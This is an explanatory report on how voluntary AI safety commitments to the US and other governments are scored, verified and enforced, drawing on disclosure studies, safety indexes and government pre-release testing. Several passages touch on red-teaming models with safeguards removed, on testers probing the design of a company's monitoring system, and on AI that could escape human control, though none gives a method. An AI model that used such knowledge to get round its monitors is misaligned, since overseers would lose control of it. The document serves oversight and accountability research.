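# Voluntary AI safety commitments: how they are checked and enforced, and whether they last

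## What did AI companies promise governments, and under what pressure?

A voluntary AI safety commitment is an AI company's public promise to test, secure or report on its systems in a stated way. Companies usually make these promises at a government's request, and breaking one carries no legal penalty of its own. The practice took hold in 2023, when generative AI (systems that produce text, images or audio on request) was in wide public use and the United States had no safety law written for it. Most of the record since then traces back to two sets of promises. The White House obtained eight commitments from leading AI companies, starting in July 2023, and the British and South Korean governments obtained the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from sixteen companies in May 2024.

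A regulator can penalize a company that violates a legal duty, such as those in the European Union's AI Act, but nobody can fine a company merely for breaking a voluntary commitment, such as a promise to the White House. A voluntary commitment also differs from a company's own policy, which the company writes for itself and can change without breaking a promise to anyone. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, adopted such a policy for severe risks, its Preparedness Framework, in 2023. At Seoul in 2024, however, companies promised governments that they would publish policies of this kind, which meant they would be keeping a promise through documents they could rewrite at will.

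Verification means that someone other than the company checks whether a declared practice exists and works. Enforcement means imposing a consequence when a company breaks a promise. Either can exist without the other. An outside tester may discover that a company skipped a safety test and have no power to act, while a regulator with the power to fine may never hear of the lapse. An external auditor judges whether a company follows its own controls, and a third-party evaluator tests the model itself. A company with weak controls could pass its audit and still release a dangerous model.

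Where outsiders have no access at all, researchers use disclosure-based scoring, which grades companies only on what they have published and counts silence as a failure. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the White House signatories this way. They acknowledge that a company may keep a promise without publishing any evidence of it. They also warn that a public pledge can give the illusion of action while the company changes nothing, which is known as symbolic adoption or, in sociology, decoupling.

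Government pressure here means anything a government does that makes a company worse off for refusing to make a promise or for breaking one. This includes threatening a law, issuing an order, opening an investigation or publicly summoning chief executives. Persistence means that a practice continues after the pressure that produced it has ended.

### The eight White House commitments

On July 21, 2023, President Joe Biden brought seven companies to the White House to announce the commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The announcement is archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Eight more companies joined on September 12, 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris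 Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple was the last to sign, on July 26, 2024, according to a White House update on its AI work.

The full wording is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. It refers to red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find out how it fails, and to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model.

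| Commitment | What the companies undertook | Limits in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Test models, with staff and independent experts, for biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks, tool use, self-replication and societal harms such as bias | Major public releases only |
| 2. Information sharing | Set up or join a forum for shared safety standards and best practices | Companies "work toward" sharing |
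| 3. Weight security | Restrict access to staff who need it, store weights securely, run an insider threat program | Unreleased weights only |
| 4. Outside reporting | Offer bounties, contests or prizes to people who report unsafe behavior | Adding AI to an existing bug bounty program is enough |
| 5. Marking AI content | Watermark AI-made audio and images or attach data on their origin; build tools to detect a company's own output | No mention of text; exempts content that is easy to tell from reality |
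| 6. Public reporting | Publish a report for each significant new public release, with capabilities, limitations and safety evaluations | Dangerous capabilities only as far as disclosure is responsible |
| 7. Societal risk research | Empower trust and safety teams, advance safety research and privacy, protect children | Companies commit "generally" |
| 8. Society's challenges | Support AI for problems such as climate change and cancer; support training for students and workers | No minimum effort |

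Companies mostly answer the sixth commitment with a system card (or model card), a document published with a model that reports its capabilities, limits and safety tests. This commitment is probably the easiest of the eight for an outsider to track, because it requires companies to publish something. The seventh and eighth are the hardest, because a company can satisfy them with almost any research grant or training scheme. Wang and colleagues single out the seventh as the clearest example of vague drafting. They also point out that the White House asked companies with very different businesses to make the same promises, so some firms that largely do not develop models pledged to protect model weights.

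A scope clause narrows the list further. Where a commitment mentions particular models, the July version covers only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. Read literally, the clause excluded every model then on the market, and a company that released a model equal to GPT-4 a month later would not have had to red-team it or report on it.

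In September the White House changed which models the commitments cover. Under its *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023), a model is in scope if it is more powerful than the signing company's own most advanced model. This made a real difference for new signatories such as Cohere and Stability AI, which might never have overtaken the industry leader and so would have promised very little about their own models under the July wording. The September wording covers each new flagship. Neither version covers a smaller, cheaper model that a company releases after its flagship. The promises on red-teaming and reporting also concern only public releases, so they do not cover a model that a company keeps for internal use, although the third commitment still covers its weights.

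The commitments have no end date. The companies "intend" them to remain in effect until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" come into force, and the clause does not tie them to the president who asked for them. Wang and colleagues note that the commitments stayed in place when Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI executive order in January 2025. The clause does not specify whose regulations count, so a company could argue that a state or European law had released it from all the commitments.

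The commitments also don't specify who does the checking. On the day of the signing, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (O'Brien and Miller, 2023) reported that some of the promises involved third-party oversight, without any detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. In the July document, the White House itself called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations".

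### The pressure behind the White House commitments

The pressure started in the spring of 2023. In April Anne Neuberger, the White House's chief cyber adviser, met executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies and urged them to consider watermarking, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. Watermarking was among the commitments companies made three months later. On May 4 Vice President Kamala Harris "summoned" the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, as Manila Bulletin's *W. House says tech giants have moral duty on AI* (2023) put it. In *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs*, Harris (2023) wrote that the private sector had an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" for the safety of its products. She added that she and Biden were prepared to advance new regulations and support new legislation,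 and that she looked forward to "the follow through and follow up in the weeks to come".

The threat of legislation came mainly from Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, who in June introduced an outline for AI laws called the SAFE Innovation Framework. The White House was also drafting an executive order, which it mentioned when it announced the seven companies' promises.

Congress was probably not much of a threat to the companies. The Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2023) reported in May that Biden's calls for stricter tech laws had little chance of progress because of political divisions. The executive order was a more credible threat, since a president can sign one without a vote, and Biden signed it on October 30, 2023.

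There is also decent evidence that pressure was not the only reason the companies signed. O'Brien and Miller noted that some technology executives had themselves called for regulation, and that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, went beyond the pledge by backing licensing for highly capable models. Smaller competitors feared that such rules would favor the rich companies already in the lead. A White House official told reporters, according to FedScoop, that the commitments would change the status quo for the companies "in some cases", which suggests that in other cases the companies were promising what they already did. The fact that companies signed under pressure is therefore weak evidence that the pressure led them to adopt the practices they promised.

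NPR's *These tech giants are at the White House today* (2023) reported that the eight companies in the second round signed one day before executives from some of the biggest AI developers were due to meet senators in a closed-door forum. The White House described the promises as a "bridge to government action" and repeated that an executive order was coming. Apple signed nine months after that order took effect. Wang and colleagues connect Apple's timing to the launch of its Apple Intelligence product.

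### The Seoul commitments

On May 21, 2024, the first day of an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the first sixteen signatories. Nine had already signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, xAI, the Chinese company Zhipu.ai, and two organizations from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organizations had joined by February 7, 2025.

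The wording, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, takes over all eight White House practices in a single sentence and then goes further. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's published set of rules for testing its models for severe risks and for what it will do when a risk threshold is reached. The companies agreed to put the following into theirs:

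- thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, with an explanation of how the company chose them and examples of situations that would cross them
- the measures that will keep risks below the thresholds, including security for unreleased weights
- the steps the company will take if a model reaches a threshold, including a process for continuing only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below

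The last item leads to the strongest promise in either set. "In the extreme", the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations could not keep risks below the thresholds. This pause pledge covers development as well as release, so a company cannot keep it just by withholding a finished model from the public.

The pledge is only as strict as its thresholds, which each company sets for itself with input from "trusted actors", including home governments "as appropriate". The company also assesses whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it may change its approach later if it explains the change publicly. The companies promised transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. In those cases they undertook to share more detail with home governments. They also promised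 to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in checking their adherence. The Seoul text is still tighter than the 2023 one in some ways. It covers models that match the most advanced ones as well as those that exceed them, which closes the gap in the July 2023 clause. It also ends with the principle that it should be possible to assess whether a company has crossed a threshold.

Governments applied less pressure for these promises than for the American ones. The British announcement contained no threat of legislation. Computer Weekly asked the responsible British ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments and whether voluntary ones were enough, and a spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit*). Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who was leading an international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the pause pledge but said other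 regulatory measures would have to accompany it. The companies did face a public deadline, because each had signed a list and agreed to publish a document before the governments met again nine months later, and anyone could see which had failed to.

### US pressure from 2023 to 2026

Pressure rose in 2023 and 2024.

- May 4, 2023: Harris meets the heads of four AI companies.
- June 2023: Schumer introduces his framework for AI legislation.
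- July 21, 2023: The first seven companies sign the White House commitments.
- September 12, 2023: Eight more companies sign. The Senate's closed-door forum follows the next day.
- October 30, 2023: Biden signs his executive order on AI.
- May 21, 2024: Sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments.
- July 26, 2024: Apple signs the White House commitments.

The federal government withdrew the pressure from January 2025.

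- January 20, 2025: Trump revokes the Biden order on his first day in office. His administration also cancels the requirement that developers share safety test results with the government, as KSL, a Utah news outlet, later reported.
- January 23, 2025: Trump signs an order to revise or rescind policies that stand in the way of AI development.
- December 11, 2025: Trump signs an order directing federal authorities to challenge certain state AI laws.

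It returned from the summer of 2026.

- June 2, 2026: Trump signs an order asking companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. The order is voluntary and rules out mandatory licensing, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The White House had called off the signing of a nearly identical draft in late May, as Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, recounts.
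- August 3, 2026: An official confirms that the administration has finalized the voluntary testing framework, in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.
- September 29, 2026: Trump and six companies sign a voluntary safety accord, the subject of Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.
- September 30, 2026: The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, confirms an investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It had opened the investigation over the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.
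- December 3, 2026: The administration and the companies agree on the accord's first deadlines, including one at the end of the month for hiring external safety auditors, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reported.

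## How much of what was promised can be confirmed from public documents?

Using public documents, an outsider can confirm about half of what companies promised the White House in 2023. For most of the rest, companies have published too little to judge. Of the twenty organizations that had signed the Seoul commitments by December 2025, twelve had published a safety framework, and only six of those frameworks had the main elements that the Seoul text calls for.

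### Scoring the White House commitments

The White House never defined what would count as keeping a commitment, so Wang and colleagues wrote their own criteria. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, worded to follow the commitments' text. The seventh commitment, for example, became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety team, advances AI safety research, takes steps on privacy and takes steps to protect children. A company scores 1 on an indicator if its own public documents contain enough evidence, and 0 if they don't. Scoring 16 signatories on 30 indicators required 480 judgments.

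The researchers used only what companies had deliberately published by December 31, 2024, such as blog posts, system cards, technical reports and product policies, and excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis. They argue that this is fairer because each company controls its own score by deciding what to publish. Besides searching by hand, they ran a script that put each question to Perplexity, an AI search engine, and then read the documents it linked to. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

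Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs and agreed on 363 of them, or 76%. The whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments and uneven documentation. With this much disagreement, a gap of one or two points between companies doesn't mean much.

OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points (83%) and Apple last with 4 (13%). The paper's table gives Anthropic 24 points, Google 23, Microsoft 22, and Amazon and Meta 20 each. (The accompanying text puts Anthropic and Microsoft level with OpenAI, but Anthropic's own score sheet adds up to 24.) The average is about 52%, and versions of the paper differ by a point or two, up to 54%. Scores vary a great deal by commitment:

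| Commitment | Indicators | Points, out of all judgments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 3 | 17 of 48 | 35% |
| 2. Information sharing | 4 | 32 of 64 | 50% |
| 3. Weight security | 3 | 8 of 48 | 17% |
| 4. Outside reporting | 2 | 11 of 32 | 34% |
| 5. Marking AI content | 4 | 59 of 64 | 92% |
| 6. Public reporting | 7 | 72 of 112 | 64% |
| 7. Societal risk research | 4 | 35 of 64 | 55% |
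| 8. Society's challenges | 3 | 17 of 48 | 35% |
| All | 30 | 251 of 480 | 52% |

Some of these points were very easy to earn. Wang and colleagues gave full credit for marking AI content to companies that make no audio or image models, which by their count is nine of the sixteen. Without those 36 judgments, the overall average would fall to about 48%. All sixteen companies also got a point for joining a forum on information sharing, because they all belonged to a consortium that the US government had set up around its AI Safety Institute. Every company also scored for reporting its model's capabilities, which it would presumably have done anyway to sell the model.

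Few companies scored on some of the more demanding indicators. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had documented red-teaming for all the risks listed in the first commitment. They were also the only companies to show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the AI Safety Institute access to their models. No company scored for helping citizens understand the technology.

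Early signatories did better than late ones. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 42.5%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of advanced AI, averaged 74%, against 39% for the other ten companies. These two findings largely overlap, because all six members signed in July. The seventh July signatory, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average. Forum membership itself adds only a point or two under information sharing, far too little to explain the gap of 35 percentage points between members and non-members.

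Wang and colleagues suspect that the gap arose because the commitments suited the first group's business better. If so, the White House started with the companies that were already closest to doing what it asked. Signing earlier is a poor explanation, because even the September group had at least 15 months before the cutoff.

### What a zero means

Weight security has the lowest average score, at 17%. The score covers three indicators: whether a company has cybersecurity practices for its model weights, whether it runs a program to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to the weights to relevant staff. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI scored two points each, Amazon and Google scored one each, and the other eleven companies scored zero, for a total of 8 out of 48 possible points.

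One of those eleven zeros is doubtful. Palantir has a zero in the summary table, but its individual score sheet gives it all three points by default because it is not a frontier model developer. With those points, the total would be 11 of 48, or 23%, and ten companies would have zeros. Palantir's overall score would rise from 37% to 47%. Neither increase would be further evidence that any company's weights are secure.

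A score of 0 does not necessarily mean that a company lacks a safeguard. Anthropic missed one point in this group because its safety framework discusses tools for managing access but does not specifically state that the company restricts access to the weights, so the researchers scored that indicator 0. It's hard to believe that Anthropic lets any employee copy its most valuable asset, so the framework probably just leaves out the statement.

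A score of zero does not show that a company broke a commitment. Wang and colleagues point out that only the sixth commitment obliges companies to publish anything. They also accept that companies can have good reasons for not publishing. Describing how a company protects its model weights may help someone steal them, and the company may have no right to publish what it has shared with governments or other firms.

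They have two replies. The first is that the companies made these promises in public, with a lot of attention, and have spoken in favor of transparency, so it is fair to judge them on what they disclose. The second is that at least one company scored on each of the three weight-security indicators, so the others could probably disclose about as much without weakening their defenses. This seems right for something like an insider threat program, since a thief gains very little from learning that one exists. But the second reply is about what companies ought to publish, and it doesn't show whether the companies that disclosed nothing have such programs.

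A zero is stronger evidence that a company did not keep a promise if keeping it would have given the company a reason to say so. Eight companies scored zero on the fourth commitment, which covers outside reporting. A reward for reporting flaws does not work if nobody knows about it, so a company that has announced no reward most likely does not offer one. Salesforce is a borderline case. It cites its bug bounty program as proof that it met the commitment, but it scored zero because it has not specified that the program covers its AI systems.

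Companies promised to publish reports under the public reporting commitment, so a missing report is much closer to a broken promise. They missed 40 of the 112 points for this commitment, and Apple got only one of its seven. But some of the missed points may not be breaches, because a company's flagship model at the end of 2024 may have fallen outside the commitment's narrow scope.

A score of 1 also proves less than it seems to. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company was also doing something that undermined the commitment. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organizations, although end-to-end encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Nobody checked whether the practices that companies describe exist, so a company could have earned a point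 by describing a security program it had never set up.

Eight of the signatories had published or discussed how they were meeting the commitments, but Wang and colleagues disagreed with some of their claims. Meta, for example, counted the public release of documentation about its models as information sharing, while the researchers gave points only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure. They praise a web page on which Anthropic lists each of its commitments next to the actions it has taken. They also describe an earlier check by *MIT Technology Review*, which asked the first seven signatories what they had done in the year since signing and got answers from all but Inflection. The magazine found a similar pattern, with more evidence of progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on information sharing and outside reporting.

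The scores cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did. The search covered everything since the beginning of 2023, half a year before the first companies signed, so a company could earn points for something it was already doing. The researchers had no scores from before the signing to compare with, and they did not score any companies that never signed. They recommend that companies making future commitments publish a report six months later stating what they did for each item, partly so that outsiders can see whether anything changed.

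### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is much easier to check because it had a deadline, the opening of the Paris summit on February 10, 2025. METR, a research nonprofit that introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, keeps a list of them. Its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the situation soon after the deadline.

Nine of the sixteen original signatories had published a safety framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI, whose framework was a working "beta" version. xAI had published only a draft. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing. IBM had summarized its existing governance practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. A month later, METR (2025) described the IBM and Samsung papers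 as "similar documents", so the count ranges from nine to twelve, depending on whether those two papers and xAI's draft are included.

The Seoul promise did not prompt all nine frameworks, since Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, before the summit. Meta published its framework about a week before the deadline, which is decent evidence that a public date made a difference to some companies.

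The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, published a tracker nine days after the deadline. It found that ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had failed to publicly fulfill at least one component of the commitment. It gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B- for Anthropic. It also called the risk thresholds of all the companies vague, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft. The grades reflect both whether a company published a framework and how good the framework is, and the second is a matter of opinion. Others still used the tally, including the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, which pointed to it in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

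Later counts rose slowly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) lists frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories. By then, according to METR's lists, 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia had also signed. The additions since the first list were Nvidia's framework and a version of xAI's that METR no longer marked as a draft. The four original signatories that had published nothing were still missing from the list ten months after the deadline.

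METR also recorded what each framework contains, so we can apply a stricter test by checking whether the frameworks include the thresholds and the pause pledge that companies agreed to at Seoul.

| What the framework contains | How many of the 12 | Which are missing it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
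| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |

Only Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all three. Cohere had none, although METR credits it with measures to secure model weights and limit misuse after release. A count of published documents would include Cohere among the companies that kept the promise, even though its framework leaves out the most important part of that promise.

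xAI's framework is a good illustration of how a company can meet a deadline on paper. When the date arrived there was a draft. The later version leans heavily on numerical benchmarks, which METR notes is unusual, and this ought to help outsiders, because a number is easier to check than a description. But the framework introduces its thresholds and procedures as ones that xAI "may utilize". A company that promises only that it may do something can't really break the promise. The framework has conditions for halting release, by METR's reading, but none for halting development, even though the Seoul text explicitly covers both.

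### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on more than their promises. Its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing and "existential safety", meaning preparation for AI that could escape human control.

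The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026 from company documents, news reports, safety benchmark results and a 35-question survey that they sent to the companies. Seven outside reviewers, mostly professors of machine learning and specialists in AI governance, then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each area, and then averaged the areas to get an overall grade, where an A is worth 4 points, a C is worth 2 and an F is worth 0.

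The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), came out in December, which makes a comparison possible:

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
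| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | not included | F (0.33) |

OpenAI's drop from C+ to C comes from a change of 0.03 points. The institute added two indicators and one reviewer between the editions, so changes that small are probably noise. xAI's score fell by almost half, which is harder to dismiss as noise. xAI also failed to return the survey for the first time since the first edition, and returning it is one of the 37 indicators. Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. I expect most companies to lose marks there because they disagree with the policy, which has little to do with whether they keep their promises.

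The grades for safety frameworks are most relevant to the Seoul promise. Five of the nine companies had a framework by June 2026. Mistral and Z.ai, which signed at Seoul as Zhipu, still had none sixteen months after the deadline. The reviewers gave companies without a framework a little credit for signing safety commitments, though one reviewer dismissed those commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

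Among companies that do have frameworks, the reviewers mainly complained that thresholds are rarely quantitative, so the public can't tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. This undercuts the Seoul principle that it should be possible to assess whether a company has crossed a threshold. The reviewers also found it unclear who has the power to act. OpenAI's leadership can override its own Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which body could halt a release independently of the executives. xAI has no defined decision-maker and no oversight body, and the reviewers called its thresholds "effectively non-binding". METR had credited xAI with conditions for halting release, but METR was checking whether the framework contained such a clause, while the reviewers asked whether anyone would have to act on it. The reviewers also judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google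 DeepMind and Meta, four of the six companies that met the strict Seoul test in December 2025, had weakened their pause pledges, which are part of that test.

The report's broadest finding is that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior". The institute found that reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. It concluded that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to safety practice.

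The finding is plausible, but it is broader than the evidence, because the institute compared one kind of public behavior with another and did not see how the companies test or secure their models internally. A company may lobby against a safety bill and still test its models carefully. The finding is also in some tension with the index's own method, since the Future of Life Institute says it cannot independently verify what companies claim and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It can't assess how companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. Wang and colleagues ran into the same gap eighteen months earlier.

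The grades may partly reflect the reviewers' own views. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. The institute says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Reviewers who worry about losing control of AI are likely to mark companies down for lacking a plan to prevent it, and a more optimistic panel might have given higher grades for the same evidence. The institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the seven reviewers disagreed. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, published a justification for each of their 480 scores, so readers can look up the reasoning behind any score they doubt.

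All of these exercises depend on companies' willingness to answer questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai returned the institute's survey, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Researchers at Stanford CRFM also asked companies to report their practices for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The same four companies did not send a report, and neither did Anthropic, which had the highest grade in the safety index. The Stanford team had to gather the evidence on these companies by hand.

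Mistral objected to its last place, telling Axios that the index penalizes open-source efforts such as its own. Mistral releases its model weights, so the businesses that use the models decide how to adapt them and which safety controls to build in. It argued that the greater risk is a handful of companies deciding behind closed doors what is safe for everyone. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without getting an answer, according to eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*, a report from the news agency AFP.

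I think Mistral's objection is partly right. Four of the five lowest-ranked companies release open models. One indicator measures whether a company stops customers from removing safeguards through further training, which is nearly impossible once the weights are public. Outsiders can also test an open model without asking its developer, but this real form of verification counts for little when the evidence is mostly company documents. The objection does not explain, however, why Mistral lacks the safety framework it promised at Seoul. Meta and Nvidia both published theirs while releasing open models.

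## Who has looked inside the companies, and what could they see?

Government agencies and a few private organizations have tested the leading companies' models before release, often with the safeguards switched off. Outsiders know much less about whether the companies follow their own safety procedures. The US government keeps most of its test results secret.

Suppose a company promises to test each new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. An outsider can confirm that the test exists by reading a written protocol. To confirm that staff ran it on a particular model before release, the outsider has to see internal records or talk to the people involved. Finding out whether the test would catch a dangerous model usually means testing the model independently and comparing the results.

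Companies' own answers do not settle the second and third claims. For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies how fully they had implemented their safety frameworks. Google DeepMind said its framework was fully implemented, Anthropic and Meta said theirs were substantially implemented, and OpenAI said implementation was in progress.

### US government testing

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, a small unit of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, as MeriTalk reported, renegotiated the agreements to reflect its own priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026.

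CAISI has good access to the companies' models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, its agreements with developers let the government evaluate models before public release. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so testers can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Experts from other agencies may take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. Taxpayers fund CAISI, so it does not depend on the companies for money.

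But this access is to models, and the announcement mentions no right to inspect a company's records. CAISI could therefore find that a model is dangerous without learning whether the company had run the tests it promised. CAISI also can't make anyone act on its findings. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to it. When the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026, CAISI had apparently tested the model days earlier, but its results seem to have had little influence on the decision.

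By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. At least five reports under its current name are public. They cover three earlier DeepSeek models, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, all of which are Chinese. The administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and American models appear in the reports mainly for comparison. Of the three Chinese developers, only Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments. The main public results for American models are from late 2024, when the US institute and its British counterpart jointly reported on tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

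The Chinese reports show why independent testing is worth having. DeepSeek's technical report presented V4 as competitive with the best American models. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance so that it could not choose them based on the results. It found that V4 did worse on several tests missing from DeepSeek's report. DeepSeek could make V4 look better than it was without falsifying anything, because it chose which results to publish. American companies also choose what goes into their system cards.

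The reports also cover safeguards, which is the closest they come to testing whether a safety measure works. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2's security and safeguards along with its capabilities. When CAISI evaluated Kimi K3 with the UK institute, it disabled the system-level safeguards of the American models it used for comparison, so the published results don't measure how well those safeguards would have worked.

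In June 2026, about a week after Trump signed his executive order on AI testing, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the order into effect. They also told it to take down the May announcement of its new agreements, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The Kimi K3 results still came out afterwards, but Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to the Commerce Department in August that CAISI was no longer publishing its results on Chinese models. The companies don't seem to have asked for the halt, and OpenAI had been pressing officials to preserve CAISI's power.

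CAISI has also become less independent of the White House. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, and his successor resigned within months. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. By November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), officials at the center, now called CAISSI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others expect the center to gain prominence and perhaps money, and both could happen. Public funding protects a tester from pressure by the companies it tests, but not from pressure by a government that wants those companies to succeed.

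### The British institute

The UK's AI Security Institute, also a government body without regulatory powers, seems to get further than CAISI. Transformer puts its funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. ABC News puts the funding ratio at eight to one because it counts only CAISI's regular $10 million a year, while Transformer adds half of a $10 million government loan. Both ratios imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

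For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave the British institute prototypes of its safeguards, the design of its monitoring system, its policy on biological content and the reasoning of its monitoring models. This material lets testers look for weak points deliberately instead of guessing from outside. Transformer found that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none by CAISI.

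This is probably the best outside evidence on whether companies' safeguards work, but much of it reaches the public through documents the companies write. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some evaluators themselves prefer to keep their full findings private, and gave some testing by the two government institutes as an example.

### The executive order and its unpublished framework

Trump's June 2026 order, Executive Order 14409, set up another route for government testing. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, uses a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to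 "trusted partners", organizations that get early access partly to help secure critical infrastructure. The government and the developers choose those partners together.

The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so the process would not cover a model that could help someone design a pathogen but had no unusual hacking skills. The order also does not require results to be published.

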